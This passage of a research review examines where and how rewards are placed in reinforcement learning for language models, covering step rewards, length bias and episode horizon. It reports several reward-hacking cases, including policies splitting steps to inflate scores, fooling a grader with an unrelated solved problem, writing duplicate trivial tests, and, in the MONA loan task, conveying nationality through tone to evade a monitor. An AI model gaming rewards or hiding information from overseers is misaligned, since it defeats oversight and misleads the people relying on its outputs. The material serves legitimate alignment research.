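Another pair of runs comes closer to changing only where the reward is placed. Both started from the model that had imitated human solutions. In one, a reward model chose the best of 96 complete solutions for the policy to imitate. In the other, each step was its own episode, and a reward model trained on human judgments of steps chose the best of 96 candidates for the next step. The final-answer error was 12.7 percent in the first run and 12.9 percent in the second, and the reasoning error was 3.4 and 3.8 percent, so the placement made no visible difference.

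This is surprising because the reward model in the first run had learned only from whether final answers were right. Yet its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time and the correctness of the final answers only 77 percent. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the reward model than solving the problem. When Uesato and colleagues used such a reward model instead of checking the final answer, reasoning errors fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent, without any human labels for steps. What the reward model had learned to recognise seems to have mattered more than where in the answer it gave its score.

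### Earning step rewards without solving the problem

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but training still needs a rule for combining the scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models and a process reward model trained on human labels. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores, so ten planning steps scored 0.9 each receive a total reward of 9, even if the solution never reaches a calculation. The other rule values a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the same ten steps receive 0.9, the same as one step would.

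With the sum, training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to planning steps earning high scores while attempts at a solution risked low ones. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3 percent at its best checkpoint, compared with 48.3 percent for a model rewarded only for correct final answers.

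Using the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. In a run that used only step rewards, exploitation began at about the 270th update, when the policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model gave these harmless openings high scores because it processed text from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. Checking final answers for one problem in ten stabilised training and raised the average to 53.3 percent.

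Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found opposite forms of exploitation with the same model, task and grader. One of their formulas combined the grader's verdict on the whole solution with the fraction of steps it accepted:

reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

If one of four steps is wrong, the fraction of correct steps is 0.75. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 smaller ones raises it to 0.95 without improving the mathematics. The policy learned to do this, splitting simple operations into needless steps. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so each step of a correct five-step solution earned 0.2, while a correct solution written as one step earned 1. With this formula, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

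Of the four reward formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared, rewarding only the verdict had the lowest test accuracy, averaging 41.1 percent over three benchmarks. The best result, 44.0 percent, came from applying the verdict selectively, so that training neither discouraged correct steps in failed solutions nor encouraged wrong steps in successful ones. This version still led to needless steps until they added a penalty. The lead of about three points is modest, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and one more correct answer on either raises the average by about a point.

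The policy also exploited a single verdict on the whole solution. Before the researchers restricted the format, it learned to add an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The grader judged the added problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.

Other recent projects describe similar failures:

- **Disappearing steps:** In *ExpRL* (2026), a marker separated the steps in each answer. After training with step rewards and a length penalty, many answers had one marker or none. This didn't happen in a run without the penalty, and the paper mainly blames the penalty, but that run also used a different version of the model.
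- **Stopping early:** *PRPO* (2026) offers a possible mathematical reason why step rewards alone can shorten answers. The probability of reaching a later position is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens before it, so updates that lower those probabilities make longer answers rarer. The derivation relies on an approximation about how updates for different positions interact.
- **Repeated criticism:** *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and earned rewards when they resembled human ones. When the reward counted only how many human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also considered precision worked at first, but the model later repeated identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.
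- **Never submitting:** According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), agents that earn a reward for each action on a website may keep filling in fields and never submit the form.

Giving step rewards only when the agent completes the task could solve the last problem, but *What Broke & Why* warns that early in training every attempt may fail, leaving the agent with no reward to learn from. It recommends always rewarding correct structure and safe behaviour, checking progress from the state of the website instead of the agent's actions, and making only secondary rewards, such as those for efficiency, depend on success.

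### Faster learning or different learning

In a control experiment relevant to this dispute, Zhong and colleagues kept the DPO rewards on each token but subtracted their sum at the end, so that the total was again just the conventional reward model's score. This version scored 27.5 percent on AlpacaEval and 19.2 percent on Arena-Hard, close to the 27.0 and 20.3 percent of the version without the subtraction. Ordinary PPO scored 19.5 and 16.2 percent, although its reward model was eight times as large. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the timing of the rewards rather than from a different objective.

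Training with the token rewards matched PPO's final performance using about an eighth of the data. It then kept improving with more data, while PPO levelled off early. PPO showed no sign of catching up in these runs, which suggests that dense rewards did more than speed up learning, although different settings might have helped PPO.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, spread a reward model's score over an answer's tokens without changing the total. They estimated each token's share by masking parts of the text and measuring how the score changed. Because redistributing the score leaves the optimum unchanged, they did not expect it alone to bring large improvements, and the results were mixed. With SHAP, one of their two estimation methods, the win rate against the supervised model rose from 48.7 to 54.0 percent on one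 dialogue dataset but fell from 57.6 to 53.8 percent on another. A tuned mixture of both methods reached 56.3 and 64.8 percent, but it benefited from a search over 25 trial settings.

Cheng and colleagues' results best fit the claim that dense rewards only speed up learning. With the minimum rule, step rewards matched the accuracy of final-answer rewards on one benchmark after about 30 percent as many training updates, and the best scores were similar. But when the same process reward model's scores were added up instead, the policy learned to plan without solving anything. The claim is therefore reasonable for the optimum when the total reward stays fixed, but even then it doesn't reliably describe the trained model, as the toxicity experiment showed. When the total depends on how many sentences or steps an answer contains, a designer should expect the policy to learn to change that number.

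## Experiments on output length

Length is convenient for studying training because it is easy to count, while quality takes judgment. Answers may grow longer during training because readers want more detail, or for reasons unrelated to readers, such as a bias in the reward model or a division in the code that computes the loss. These two kinds of cause are easy to confuse because both can produce longer text and higher scores.

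### Where a summary ends

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarizer with open models and describe more than 20 implementation details, several of which affect length. One is the choice of padding token, which training software adds to short texts to bring them up to a common length. Many programs use the end-of-sequence token as padding. Supervised training ignores padding, so it then also ignores the token that marks the real end of each summary, and the model often fails to stop. A separate padding token avoids the problem.

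A reward model computes a number at every token of a summary, but its training adjusts only the number at the end-of-sequence token. The earlier numbers are not meaningful as scores, and Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative. In one summary that ended "leave me alone?", the number was −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone" and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token, and only the last was used as the summary's score.

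A summary that reaches the length limit without an end-of-sequence token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave it −1. They suspect that OpenAI did the same, because the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended within the limit. The rule is meant to give every output a defined reward and to discourage the policy from running past the limit.

Whether the rule achieves the second purpose depends on the rewards that finished summaries receive. In one post, a 22-year-old in a five-year relationship has fallen for a friend and wants the feelings to go away. A supervised model's one-sentence summary mentioned the feelings for a friend but omitted the relationship, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored it −3.4. The human-written summary scored −1.7. Both summaries ended properly, but under this reward model both would have received a lower reward than a summary that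 never ended.

If the value function predicts a reward of −3 for such a post, an unfinished summary, which receives −1, has an advantage of about 2, so training makes unfinished summaries more likely. Once the policy usually scores above −1, the same reward makes them less likely. The trained models did learn to end their summaries, perhaps because supervised training had already taught them to.

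A larger penalty removes the risk. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter assistants and gave cut-off answers "a large negative number (e.g., -10.0)". On test comparisons, the lowest scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models averaged between −3.0 and −5.5, depending on model size, so an unfinished summary scored at −10 would have ranked below practically any finished one. But reward models differ in scale, so a penalty large enough for one may be too small for another. None of the four other implementations that Ivison and colleagues compared with their own had such a rule.

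A summary can end properly and still be bad. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models over-optimised, reaching average log ratios of about 50 and 85. They earned higher total rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. The policy had begun to run words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and the paper does not explain why.

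### Dividing rewards by their spread

Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the token rewards in each batch using their mean and standard deviation σ:

new reward = (reward − mean) / σ + mean

Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. At similar lengths, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the difference in preference seems to have come from length. Huang and colleagues point out that the longer summaries may have been better, or GPT-3.5 may merely favour length.

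They give no reason for the shortening, but the formula contains a possible one. Rearranged, it reads

new reward = reward / σ + mean × (1 − 1/σ)

The second term adds the same constant to every token's reward, so its total depends on the summary's length. Suppose all summaries have 40 tokens and a final score of 3, and ignore the KL penalty. The mean token reward is then 0.075, σ is about 0.47, and the constant is −0.085. On the original scale, each token lowers the total reward by about 0.04 points, so ten more tokens would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to make up for the loss. If the mean were negative, the constant would be positive, and extra tokens would increase the total reward. Nobody has tested this explanation, which assumes that the software adds the constant only to the summary's tokens and not to the padding after them.

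In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried a related step on answers to general questions, subtracting a running average from each answer's score and dividing by a running standard deviation. Average length fell from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated judges rated the answers about as good as those from ordinary PPO. This version adds no constant to each token, so the cause described above can't explain both results. Another plausible cause is that dividing scores by a number above 1 has the same effect as raising β. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β instead, the answers averaged 120 tokens.

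### When the score follows length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues mainly asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains automatically generated preferences about dialogue.

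They sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward within each group before and after PPO. If the whole gain came from writing longer answers, the averages within groups would stay the same. They also trained policies with no reward model at all, using only the reward

1 − |length / target − 1|

which peaks when an answer has the target length. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

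| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after ordinary PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Ordinary PPO's wins against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average length with the length-only reward | 118 tokens | 252 tokens | 98 tokens |

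The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is less reliable because answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so few groups contained enough of both to compare. In a run with a larger β, the lengths stayed closer together and the share was 15 percent, which is still small. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from longer answers.

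The length-only results suggest that the learned reward models contributed nothing beyond length, at least according to the language models used as judges. However, length alone doesn't explain the wins. Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model. These answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained for length, but won only 48 percent of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training lengthened answers to 167 tokens and lowered the win rate from 56 to 53 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents the policy from lengthening answers in trivial ways, such as repetition, so it has to make them more descriptive.

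The reward models were much more sensitive to length than the preferences they learned from. The preferred answer was the longer one in only 56 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. OpenAI's 2020 reward model had similarly exaggerated its labelers' preference for length.

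Singhal and colleagues then balanced the preference data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward almost vanished, and the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203. The judges preferred these answers to those of ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time, so much of the length that ordinary training had added on Stack did not improve the answers in their view. But balancing the data left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance at predicting preferences, and on RLCD the correlation only fell to 0.62.

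### Dividing the loss by length

Length can also grow when the reward takes no account of it. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but in its usual form it averages the loss over each answer's own tokens before averaging over answers, so the weight of each token in the update is

advantage / number of tokens in the answer

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 has a weight of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long.

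Suppose a model can either state a wrong result immediately or write "Wait" and reach a wrong result 900 tokens later. The two outcomes are equally bad and earn the same reward, but training discourages stating the result ten times as strongly as it discourages writing "Wait", so probability shifts towards the longer mistake. This affects the choice as if the designer had given the long wrong answer a higher score. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because training reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

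Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer in training. They argue that the division may have caused part of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

The correction, Dr. GRPO, divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum allowed length. It also omits GRPO's division of each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it. If half are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 with the division and 0.5 without it.

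The experiments compared GRPO with the corrected method on competition mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward improved. When the improvement slowed, GRPO's answers kept growing, while the corrected method's levelled off. On five benchmarks, the corrected method's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. The runs differed both in dividing by answer length and in dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so they don't strictly isolate the effect of length, although the argument does predict shorter wrong answers.

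Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning on both correct and wrong answers gave longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct answers alone. This also fits the idea that weakly discouraged mistakes are a source of the extra length.

The division by length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the published PPO objective doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length gives every token the same weight. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the division introduces a bias.

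### Answers that run out of room

*DAPO* (2025) describes a different correction and a more careful treatment of answers that hit the length limit. Its developers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested DAPO, an open training system, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. DAPO adds up the loss over all tokens of all answers and divides by the total number of tokens. With one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, GRPO multiplies the advantage by 1/200 for each token of the short answer and by 1/2,000 for each token of the long one, while DAPO multiplies it by 1/1,100 for every token.

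DAPO's developers wanted to discourage very long answers full of gibberish and repetition, which GRPO did too weakly, and to have the policy learn more from good long answers. The change raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only from 41 to 42 percent, but they report that training became more stable and that length grew in a healthier way.

Cut-off answers mattered more. By default, the system punished any answer that exceeded the limit, and a sound line of reasoning could therefore count as a failure just because it was long. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update raised the score from 30 to 36 percent. The team later added a gradual penalty, which raised it from 38 to 41:

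- **Up to 16,384 tokens:** no penalty.
- **From 16,384 to 20,480 tokens:** a penalty that grows steadily from 0 to 1.

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A length penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and to 0 at 20,480, but it never makes a shorter wrong answer the better choice. The team added its changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order, and with only 30 problems in the competition, a gain of one point could easily be due to chance.

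Excluding cut-off answers from training makes sense when the length limit exists to save computation. A summarizer's limit is different because readers want short summaries, and not penalizing overlong ones weakens the pressure on the policy to stop in time. Singhal and colleagues tried removing overlong answers from PPO training. This reduced the average length to 127 tokens on WebGPT, but the reward did not improve on the other two datasets.

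Liu and colleagues and the DAPO team used programs to check final answers, with no human feedback. The arithmetic of the length division carries over to RLHF, because it depends only on an answer's advantage and its length, but the direction of the effect may not. If a reward model favours long answers, those answers will mostly have positive advantages, so the division will weaken their reinforcement, which would slow the growth in length. Singhal and colleagues used TRL, one of the five implementations with the division, but their answers grew longer under reward models that strongly favoured length, so the division is unlikely to be the main cause. The gains on mathematics problems are not evidence that a chat assistant would improve by similar amounts.

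### Length control in 2026

There is no standard method for controlling length. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide from November 2026, presents Dr. GRPO and DAPO as established fixes for GRPO. These fixes remove a bias in the loss, but they don't stop a policy from writing more when the reward model gives longer outputs higher scores. To prevent that, designers usually add a length term to the reward, and they disagree mainly about how to combine it with quality.

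Simply adding the length term to the reward has a known weakness. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong, so only the length term separates their rewards. Suppose two wrong answers lose 0.01 and 0.02 points for length. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are 1 and −1, as large as if one had been right, so training reinforces the shorter answer even though it is wrong.

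Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead:

new reward = reward / (1 + 0.33 × length / average length in the group)

An answer of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60 percent. An answer with no reward gains nothing from being short. Shrinking a negative reward would favour long answers, so the team first converted the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

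Before training on real chat prompts, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,171 tokens per answer on the Arena-Hard benchmark and scored 77.2. After training, it averaged 2,343 tokens and scored 90.6 with ordinary GRPO, and averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 with the multiplied reward. In this case, doubling the length brought no benefit that showed in the judge's scores. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary training nearly tripled the length of answers on AlpacaEval and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9, while the multiplied reward raised it to 44.1 with little extra length.

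Training a model to give shorter answers can also make it less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the largest one. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline.

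Each setting had four runs. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to text that sounds confident. The policy therefore cut some words that a reader would have needed to judge how far to trust the answer.

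Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found another problem with putting length into the reward, which is more serious when scores are graded than when they are pass or fail. Suppose three answers score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. The second is above the average of 0.76, so training would reinforce it. If the other two are short and each receive a bonus of 0.05, the average rises to 0.79 and training discourages the second answer, although its reward is unchanged. When Weng and colleagues applied the multiplied reward to stored groups of answers, 11.73 percent of advantages changed sign with graded scores, compared with 0.30 percent after they converted the scores to pass or fail.

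Their alternative computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to short answers with a positive advantage. The bonus is larger when the good answers in a group are close in quality. Quality alone therefore determines whether training reinforces an answer, and length can affect only how strongly.

They compared it with the multiplied reward and with a method that NVIDIA used for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, setting each to shorten answers by about 30 percent. On average over three benchmarks, their method kept 98 to 102 percent of the improvement from training on quality alone, while the other two kept 68 to 76 percent. Li, Lou and colleagues reported a much better result for the multiplied reward. The two teams used different prompts and benchmarks, and each tested its own method against a rival's, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The averages also hide a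 drop in GLM-4.7-Flash's score on a test of following precise instructions, from 53 to 40 percent after training on quality alone. None of the methods for controlling length reversed this drop.

None of these methods determines how long an answer should be. Most compare an answer with others from the same policy, so if all of them are too long, the shortest still counts as concise. The length-adjusted judgments in OpenAI's book project did not set a target length either. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, bases the target on a reference answer. The penalty starts at twice the reference's length and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times. With a 20-word reference, for example, a 60-word answer loses 0.25. This works only where someone has already written an answer of the length readers want.

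## Experiments on how far an episode extends

OpenAI's book summarisation project used short episodes, so the model got no reward when its summary of a passage improved the higher-level summary built from it. Some researchers recommend short episodes as a safety measure, because a model that gets credit for later rewards may learn to secure them dishonestly. Others say short episodes lead chatbots to guess what a user wants instead of asking.

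### Cutting the link between steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the case for short episodes. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to. This amounts to using a discount factor of 0 between steps and adding the estimate to the score. Scoring each step separately, as in the mathematics experiments, is not enough, because ordinary training still credits early steps with later scores.

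MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a bad strategy earns a high total only if at least two steps work together. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a programming task where this can happen:

1. The model reads a description of a small Python problem, such as sorting a list of numbers.
2. It writes ten tests, each an input with the correct output. Another language model marks each test for validity and correctness but ignores whether the ten tests cover the problem.
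3. The model reads the problem again with its own tests and writes the code. Its reward is the share of those tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length.

Marks for the tests carry a tenth of the weight of marks for the code. Suppose the model writes ten varied tests, all correct, and its code passes eight of them. Ignoring the length penalty, it earns 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If it writes one easy test ten times, the tests still get full marks and simple code passes them all, so it earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours the copies. Under MONA, that step earns 0.1 in both cases.

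After about 500 updates, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times. For the sorting problem, the test was the already sorted list from 1 to 5, and the model's code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA's code did better on good-quality hidden tests. Both methods used the same scoring, so the result is good evidence that the flow of credit between steps caused the cheating.

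The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini 1.5 Flash already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The approval also didn't reward the MONA model more for varied tests than for copies, so the variety presumably came from habits it had before training, which MONA did nothing to remove.

### Hiding information from a monitor

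In another task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from its summary whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

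MONA reached roughly this limit. Ordinary training exceeded it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor, because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, whom the data marked for acceptance, the summary contained the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary contained a warning that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on applications also greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but did not affect MONA's, which confirms that nationality influenced the ordinarily trained model's decisions.

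The useful correlation and the shared credit were apparently enough for the model to learn to convey nationality through tone, even without a penalty for mentioning it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

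Ordinary training doesn't always find such schemes. In an auction task that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two models could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this and earned more, but they settled on competitive bidding under both methods. The team suspects that problems with the training set-up caused this.

### The camera and the boxes

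In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes 8 moves and the cheat takes 20, the agent earns 0.92 for the intended solution and 1.80 for the cheat.

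In the data that Google DeepMind released, agents trained with ordinary PPO cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes by the end of training and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the rates were 0 and 99.9 percent. In a simpler version without a neural network, cheating became more common as the researchers lengthened the period over which the agent counted rewards while keeping the approval the same.

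MONA also removed cheating when training started from an agent that always cheated. That result can't be explained by the agent never happening to try the cheat.

However, the approval in these runs came from a solution that already did the task as intended, which a real overseer would rarely have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this approval with the difference between the estimates of two simple classifiers, one for how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour and one for how likely it was to belong to cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

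Heath's experiments were small. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. One of the classifiers had also learned to recognise cheating, whereas MONA is supposed to help when the overseer can't. Heath took the figures for ordinary training and exact approval from the released data rather than repeating the large PPO runs. An independent full-scale replication would be useful.

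### The costs of MONA

A model trained with MONA can learn plans that an overseer could not carry out, but only if the overseer can see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant, and which MONA would probably not have reinforced. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. The loss of performance therefore comes from the overseer's imperfect foresight rather than from short episodes themselves.

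MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could read its own tests and write code that simply returned the expected outputs, and a chatbot could flatter its user in a single reply. Smaller steps are easier to check, but they require more judgments and the overseer has to predict further ahead. Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring instead.

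It might seem safer to replace the overseer's forecast with a test of what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. A frozen copy of a model read each summary and made the decision, and its score became the approval for the summary. Cheating returned. The summarizer learned a tone that led the frozen model to the decision matching the applicant's nationality. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the score for that step now included the later result. A designer who wants MONA's protection must therefore control what goes into the score as well as how far rewards travel. (Simulated consequences may still help people judge a single reply, which is a different use.)

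### Replies that pay off later

Designers sometimes want to reward a later result. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a function that splits a text file into words. The chatbot could write the code immediately or first ask what to do with punctuation. If a grader scores only the next reply, the code will probably score higher because it looks helpful and the question provides no code, even if the chatbot guessed wrong about the punctuation.

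Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to take the rest of the conversation into account. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user continued the conversation, and the reply's reward was the average score of the resulting conversations. The score was

task success − penalty for length + interactivity

Task success measured, for example, whether the final code worked. The penalty covered all the text the user had to read or write and had a maximum of 1. Another language model rated interactivity from 0 to 1.

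In an example like the one above, the original model wrote code at once. It converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, though the user had asked for none of this. Its final code was still wrong after the user's corrections. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its final code passed every test. A grader that judged the helpfulness of single replies rated the immediate code higher. A grader that checked only whether the reply solved the task gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no solution. The score that included the next two or three turns was much higher for the questions.

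| | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document tasks | 46 | 62 | 92 |

All of these results come from conversations with simulated users, and the rise in interactivity is partly to be expected because interactivity was rewarded. A better test of the horizon compared training rewards on document editing. One reward scored only the current reply for task success, length and interactivity, while the others applied the same measures after one to three further turns. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity, which suggests that the extra turns mattered and not just the choice of measures.

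Wu, Galley and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three assistants. People gave the trained model higher ratings than the original and spent 10.4 percent less time with it. Telling the original model to ask questions worked less well, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The study required at least eight turns, so it may have favoured an assistant good at long conversations over one that could finish the document in a single reply.

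The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a set of questions about short texts, which it had not trained on. It did so for 52.8 percent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72.3 percent of clear questions directly, compared with 90.4 percent for the original. If an unnecessary clarifying question is as bad as a missing one, the trained model does better only when more than a third of questions are ambiguous.

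CollabLLM's reward resembles the approval that brought cheating back in the loan task, because both credit a reply for what another model does later. The model being trained could earn more reward by helping the simulated user, or by steering that user towards a conversation that scores well. Wu, Galley and colleagues found useful questions and suggestions in the trained model's replies, but their measures would not necessarily reveal subtle steering.

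### Comparing whole conversations

Human judges face the same difficulty as automatic ones. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, observe that a judge can't easily choose between a direct answer and a request for details without seeing how the user responds, so they trained models on comparisons of whole conversations.

In their main experiment, one language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with particular preferences, such as learning through discussion. A more capable model, Gemini Ultra, compared complete lessons on how clear and enthusiastic the teaching was and how much it encouraged the student to ask questions and take part. For comparison, the researchers also trained teachers on judgments of single turns, and told the judge to consider each turn's effect on the whole lesson.

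With a teacher of 770 million parameters, lessons from whole-conversation training won 55 percent of comparisons against those from single-turn training, as judged by Gemini Ultra. With 3 billion parameters, they won 82 percent. Both versions used an ordinary reward model, so they are reasonably comparable. A further method, which compared the current policy's conversations with one another instead of using a fixed reward model, won 86 percent of comparisons against the larger whole-conversation teacher. This second gain came from the change in scoring, because both methods credited the whole conversation.

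Another version of single-turn training continued the lesson from each of two possible replies and compared the endings. It did no better than judging the turns directly, even though the judge could see the consequences of each reply, and whole-conversation training beat it in 59 percent of comparisons by a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that such judgments go out of date because they depend on how a lesson would continue under the policy that generated the data, and the policy changes during training. A question that was useless because the old teacher ignored the student's answer may be valuable once the teacher has learned to use such answers.

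The experiment used small models, simulated students and automatic judges, so the percentages may not carry over to people. They also measure only how often the judges preferred one lesson to another, so they don't show which of the teacher's habits changed.

Long episodes help a model pursue whatever goal the reward contains. In a second task, a model played a car dealer, and its reward was the sale price. Lang and colleagues note that a very high opening price can look bad on its own and still be part of a good strategy for the seller. The customer would have been better off if the model had never learned this strategy.

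### A second attempt that changes nothing

Adding steps to an episode does not guarantee that a model will learn to use them. In 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A model solved a math problem, read a message saying that its solution might contain an error, and tried again. The message did not reveal whether there was an error. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of problems on the first attempt but only 41.4 percent on the second.

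The simplest approach is to reward both attempts for being correct. This taught models to write the best first answer they could and then leave it almost unchanged. On the training problems, that strategy can earn as much reward as real correction, because a correct answer left unchanged is rewarded on both attempts. It is also easier to learn, since the model can already repeat an answer but must find an error before correcting it.

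Kumar and colleagues made two changes. They began by training the second attempt while a strong KL penalty kept the first close to the original model's. The model therefore still made ordinary mistakes and had something to correct. They then rewarded both attempts but added a bonus to the second:

α × (second score − first score)

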